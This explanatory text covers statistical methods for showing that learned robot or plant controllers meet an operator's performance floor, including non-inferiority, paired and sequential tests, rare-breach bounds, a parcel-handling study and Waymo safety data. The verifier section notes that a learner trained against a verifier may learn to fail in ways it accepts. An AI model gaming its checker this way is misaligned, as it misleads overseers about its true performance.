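A learner with a written safety limit and an accurate model does not need any safe demonstrations. It can learn the goal from the operator's runs and leave safety to the filter or model checker. The filter needs recorded states from which it is still possible to continue safely, even if the operator's next action was unsafe. Counterexample-guided learning needs a safe starting policy, but for some machines that policy can be to do nothing.

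If the limit is unknown, unsafe demonstrations are far less useful. CoCoRL has no safe policies to combine, and methods that assume recorded states are safe will treat dangerous states as safe too. OSIL can learn from rejected runs, but someone has to know which runs to reject, and the remaining runs have to be less dangerous on average. If every run breaks the limit in the same way, the records look the same as if there were no limit. Information about the limit then has to come from another source, such as an engineer's calculation or people marking dangerous positions while the machine is switched off.

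At Texas City, the written procedure gave a target for the liquid level, so engineers could have based a filter on it without examples of safe start-ups. But a filter that relied on the faulty level indicator would have let the tower keep filling.

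## How many trials show that the learner meets the floor?

A proof about a learner or its filter depends on assumptions about the machine, and one faulty sensor can make them false. Engineers can also test the finished learner on the machine, which requires neither a model nor a theory of distribution shift. Estimates from old logs can rule out some bad policies before the test. But a test covers only the conditions under which it was done, and it can require more trials than any plant could run.

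### Fixing the slack in advance

An engineer might run the learner and the operator 20 times each, find no statistically significant difference and conclude that they are equally good. But if the reactor's scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 20 points, a test of this size would miss a true loss of 10 points about two times out of three. *Difference tests* look for evidence that two averages differ, so a small test that finds none proves very little. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026), which compares AI agents with skilled people at analysing software, therefore uses a *non-inferiority test* instead. It works like this:

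1. Before the trials, the engineer fixes the slack, which is the largest loss that does not matter in practice.
2. The starting assumption is that the learner is worse than the operator by at least the slack.
3. After the trials, the engineer calculates a 95% lower confidence limit for J(learner) − J(operator).
4. The learner passes only if this limit is above −slack.

Medical researchers use such tests to approve milder treatments. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) describes the CAP-IT trial, which tested lower doses and shorter courses of an antibiotic in children with pneumonia. The trial allowed a margin of 8 percentage points. The measured difference was 0.1 points, with a 90% interval from −3.8 to 3.9, so the treatment passed.

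For the reactor, if the learner and the operator are truly equal, an 80% chance of passing requires

start-ups by each = 2 × (2.49 × standard deviation / slack)².

With a slack of 3 points, showing that the learner meets the floor takes about 550 start-ups by the learner and 550 by the operator. If the learner is truly 3 points better than the operator, about 140 each are enough.

An engineer who chooses the slack after seeing the results can always find one that the learner meets. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends basing the slack on a practical requirement, such as a service agreement, instead of a round number. Engineers should also compare each updated version of the learner with the operator. If each version only has to come within 3 points of the last, the learner could lose 30 points over ten updates and still pass every test.

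### Success rates and matched starts

Many robot tests record only success or failure. As a rule of thumb, the 95% confidence interval from n such trials extends about 1/√n either side of the measured success rate, for success rates between 25% and 75% and at least 36 trials (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025, *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*). That is about 10 percentage points either side with 100 trials, and about 5 with 400. Robotics researchers typically run between 10 and 60 trials.

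Part of the variation comes from the starting conditions, and *paired trials* remove it by running both controllers from the same starts. Suppose feed quality affects the reactor so strongly that the learner's and operator's scores have a correlation of 0.8. Then 110 pairs of start-ups give the same precision as 550 separate start-ups by each controller. Nobody can repeat a start exactly on a real plant, but engineers could split a batch of feed between two start-ups and randomly choose which controller goes first.

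When two controllers are tested on the same items and each trial ends in success or failure, only the pairs of trials in which exactly one controller succeeds help show which is better. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) compares success rates on the same items with the exact McNemar test, which calculates the probability that fair coin flips would split such pairs at least as unevenly.

### A copy that matched its operator at normal speed

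In *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?*, Enwerem, Baras and Belta (2026) used matched starts to compare copies with their operator at different speeds. A simulated humanoid robot picked up a small parcel, turned it 90 degrees, carried it 33 cm and pushed it into a receptacle with 10 mm to spare on each side. The operator was a script that followed fixed waypoints.

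The program made 300 demonstrations at speeds from half to twice normal, and the researchers trained the copies on the 297 that succeeded. The speed changed only after the pick-up, so doubling it shortened a run from 14.1 to 10.2 seconds. The researchers chose the range of speeds from the operator's performance alone, before they tested any copy.

Three of the controllers used ACT, an action-chunking method, and differed only in the random starting values of their networks. The others used DAgger and Diffusion Policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from random ones. Every controller made 100 attempts at each speed, from the same 100 starting conditions.

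| Controller | Normal speed | 1.5 times normal | Twice normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 100% | 99% | 84% |
| ACT, copy A | 100% | 91% | 53% |
| ACT, copy B | 70% | 58% | 36% |
| ACT, copy C | 62% | 44% | 14% |
| Diffusion Policy | 68% | 73% | 54% |
| DAgger | 3% | 1% | 3% |

*Success rates from Enwerem and colleagues.*

An engineer who tested copy A only at normal speed would have found it as good as its operator. But 100 successes in 100 trials give a 95% interval of 96% to 100% for the success rate, so the copy could still fail in 4% of runs. At twice normal speed, which the demonstrations included, the operator and the copy both succeeded from 42 starts, only the operator succeeded from another 42, only the copy succeeded from 11, and neither succeeded from 5. If the two were equally good, a split as uneven as 42 to 11 would occur about once in 40,000 tests.

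The gap is 31 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 18 to 44. Copy A would need a slack of more than 40 points to pass a non-inferiority test at this speed. Pairing did not narrow the interval here, because the two controllers mostly failed from different starts.

Copies A, B and C ended training with almost the same loss (0.0388, 0.0403 and 0.0405), yet their success rates at normal speed ranged from 62% to 100%. A test result therefore applies only to the network tested, and a retrained network needs a new test.

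More demonstrations helped at normal speed but hardly at all at the highest speed. Enwerem and colleagues retrained copy A on 50 and 100 demonstrations, and it succeeded in 27% and 44% of trials at normal speed, compared with 100% when trained on the full set. At twice normal speed, it succeeded in 46% of trials with 50 demonstrations, 44% with 100 and 53% with the full set.

Of copy A's 47 failures at that speed, 35 left the parcel misaligned and 10 jammed it. All 16 of the operator's failures were jams. To look for the cause, the researchers let each controller grasp the parcel and then had a shared controller reproduce the operator's later movements. The robot never dropped the parcel on the way to the receptacle after grasps by copy A or the operator, but at twice normal speed it completed the task in only 64 runs after copy A's grasps, compared with 95 after the operator's. Dropped parcels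 therefore don't explain the gap, and copy A's later commands can't explain all of it.

The study covers one simulated task with constant friction. The copies received exact positions instead of camera images, so the size of the gap could be quite different on a real robot.

### Stopping a test early

An engineer may want to stop testing once the answer looks clear, or add trials if it does not. Either choice makes the results of a standard test misleading, because each extra look at the data is another chance to be fooled by luck. Snyder and colleagues confirmed in simulation that repeating a standard test after each trial produces more false positives than the test's stated limit allows.

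Their method, STEP, is a *sequential test*, which allows the engineer to check the results repeatedly as trials accumulate. The engineer fixes a maximum number of trials and a limit on the risk of a false positive, such as 5%. STEP spreads this risk evenly over the trials, so a 5% limit over 500 trials allows 0.01% per trial. It calculates in advance which combinations of successes are uneven enough to stop the test after each trial.

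In a towel-folding test, one policy succeeded in 56% of 50 trials and another in 92%. STEP would have stopped after 19 to 23 trials of each, depending on the maximum number of trials allowed. Small differences take many trials to detect. When a robot put a carrot on a plate in 68% of trials with few distracting objects and 59% with more, 100 trials in each condition were not enough for a decision. If those were the true rates, the researchers estimate that a confident answer would take about 500.

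STEP tests whether one policy is better than another, so it would rarely approve a learner that merely equals its operator. A later method is easier to adapt. N-SCORE, from Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, starts with an evidence value of 1 and, after each pair of trials, multiplies it by

1 + ξ × (learner's score − operator's score).

Scores run from 0 to 1. The method chooses ξ, also between 0 and 1, from the earlier pairs. When the evidence reaches 20, the test stops and we conclude that the learner is better. If the learner is not better, the evidence does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%.

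Adding the slack to each difference turns this into a non-inferiority test. If the learner scores 75 points on the reactor and the operator 70, then with a slack of 3 and ξ = 0.5, the evidence is multiplied by 1 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 1.04. With the best choice of ξ and no correlation within pairs, the test takes roughly 530 pairs on average if the two are truly equal, and about 80 if the learner is 5 points better.

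N-SCORE can also use partial credit, which distinguishes a robot that completes 90% of a task from one that never moves. On existing robot data, it needed up to 70% fewer trials than tests that fix the number in advance. *AnyRank* (2026) extends sequential testing to rankings of several policies.

### Breaches that seldom happen

Constraints need far more trials than average scores, because a breach may be too rare to appear in a test at all. If the true breach rate is p, the probability of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper limit on the rate after n clean runs:

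p ≈ 3/n.

The reactor's operator breaches the temperature limit in 2% of start-ups. Showing that the learner does so no more often takes about 150 clean start-ups, and showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. At the Texas City pace of 19 start-ups in five years, these tests would last about 40 years and 7,900 years. In the food-cutting test of SECURE, the knife never touched the arm in ten trials, which leaves an upper limit of 26%. (The 3/n approximation is slightly too high for so few trials.)

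A good learner can easily fail such a test. One that breaches the limit in 1% of start-ups, half as often as the operator, has only a 22% chance of completing 150 without a breach. If it breaches the limit in 0.1% of start-ups, the chance is 86%. An engineer who wants to allow one breach needs about 240 start-ups and has to choose this plan before testing begins.

These calculations also treat the operator's 2% breach rate as exact. If it came from two breaches in 100 recorded start-ups, the 95% interval for the operator's true rate runs from about 0.6% to 7%. It would take about 500 start-ups without a breach to be confident that the learner matches an operator whose true rate is 0.6%.

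### Driverless cars and human drivers

Few learners have enough trials to measure rare failures, but driverless taxis do. Waymo's results show how much work a fair comparison with people takes, though they are not evidence about behaviour cloning, because Waymo's cars do not simply copy human drivers.

Waymo's own analysis covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver, up to June 2026. The cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, or 82% fewer. The rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths was 95% lower. The company considers its mileage still too low to compare fatal crashes separately.

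Waymo estimates the human injury rate from police records in the areas where it operates, giving more weight to the places where its cars drive most. It then raises that rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74%. The benchmark is the average driver, including drunk and distracted ones, so it is easier to beat than an alert professional. The results also combine many versions of the software, and a new version could be better or worse than their average.

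An independent study by IIHS, an institute funded by insurers, reached a similar result with less data. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report. In Austin, the rate of these crashes was 4% higher than for human drivers, but the sample was small. The researchers had to judge which minor incidents a person would have reported, and they could calculate rates only for Waymo because other companies did not publish their mileage.

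Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from freeways after they repeatedly drove into construction zones. The department called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). One car had also tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*). Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

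The ban is consistent with the 82% reduction because the two concern different roads. Crash rates also leave out dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. Like copy A, a system can do very well in the conditions that make up most of its test and poorly in others.

Permits require far fewer test miles than these comparisons need. Fredly (2026) reports in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* that California's new rules require 50,000 test miles in each phase for light vehicles. With no injury crashes in 50,000 miles, the upper limit on the injury crash rate is 60 per million miles, about 16 times Waymo's human benchmark. Lowering that limit to the benchmark would take about 800,000 miles without an injury crash. The state therefore also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle's hardware, software and operations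 are safe.

### Simulators and automatic verifiers

A simulator can run 30,000 start-ups overnight, but those runs show a breach rate below 1 in 10,000 only for the simulated reactor. If a real valve sticks in one start-up in 500 and the simulator does not model this, no number of simulated runs will reveal the problem. Simulated trials are more useful for finding failures and deciding which real trials to run. AnyRank can use simulation results as a starting point for its tests on real robots.

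Someone or something also has to judge each trial. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 *verifiers*, which score how well a robot behaved. The judgement can come from a person, a written rule, a trained model, or the policy's own signals, such as its uncertainty. Across these groups, the survey finds that a high score is weaker evidence about the task when the judgement is faster and takes fewer resources.

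An inaccurate verifier can make a non-inferiority test too easy. Suppose the operator succeeds in 90% of trials and the learner in 80%, and the verifier accepts 95% of successes but also 20% of failures. The measured success rates are then 87.5% for the operator and 80% for the learner, so the measured gap is 7.5 points instead of 10. With a slack of 8 points, the learner should fail but would pass given enough trials.

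The bias grows if engineers trained the learner with the same verifier, because the learner may have learned to fail in ways that the verifier accepts. If the verifier accepts half of the learner's failures, the reported gap is only 1.5 points. Engineers can estimate the verifier's error rates by having a person check a random sample of its verdicts, separately for the learner and the operator.

World models, which generate video of what a robot would do, can cause a similar error. Wan and colleagues warn that a generated run may succeed where the real robot would have failed, which makes the policy look better than it is.

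Written rules are often more reliable, but they may only be able to rule out success, not confirm it. Enwerem and colleagues checked whether the robot's fingers could resist a push or twist from any direction, a property called *force closure*. None of the 414 grasps without it led to success, for any controller at any speed. But all 700 of the operator's grasps had force closure, including those in its failed runs, so force closure does not guarantee success.

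### Operators who vary or decline

A floor defined relative to the operator's performance changes when that performance does. If the learner is tested in winter and the operator in summer, a change in the feed could look like a difference in skill. Mixing their trials in random order avoids this. It also helps when operators tire or improve with practice during the test, although the sequential tests described above assume that conditions stay the same throughout.

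Differences between operators limit what extra trials can achieve. Suppose a company tests five operators from a large workforce, and individual averages vary with a standard deviation of 8 points. The average of the five will typically differ from the workforce average by about 3.6 points, which is more than the slack of 3. More start-ups by the same five people would not reduce this error. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) similarly warns that when software tests are grouped by project, statistical corrections cannot make up for having too few projects.

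Operators may also lose skill once the learner handles most of the work. If their average falls from 70 points to 62, a learner that has deteriorated to 60 still meets a floor with a slack of 3. A fixed minimum of 67, based on the operators' original average, would reveal the decline. But a learner can also fall below a fixed minimum because the feed has become worse for everyone, so engineers need both comparisons to tell what has changed.

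The parcel study has an extreme case of a declining operator: the program, which succeeded in 29% of trials at 2.5 times normal speed and in none at three times. Copy A also failed every trial at three times normal speed, so it matched its operator exactly, as it did at normal speed.
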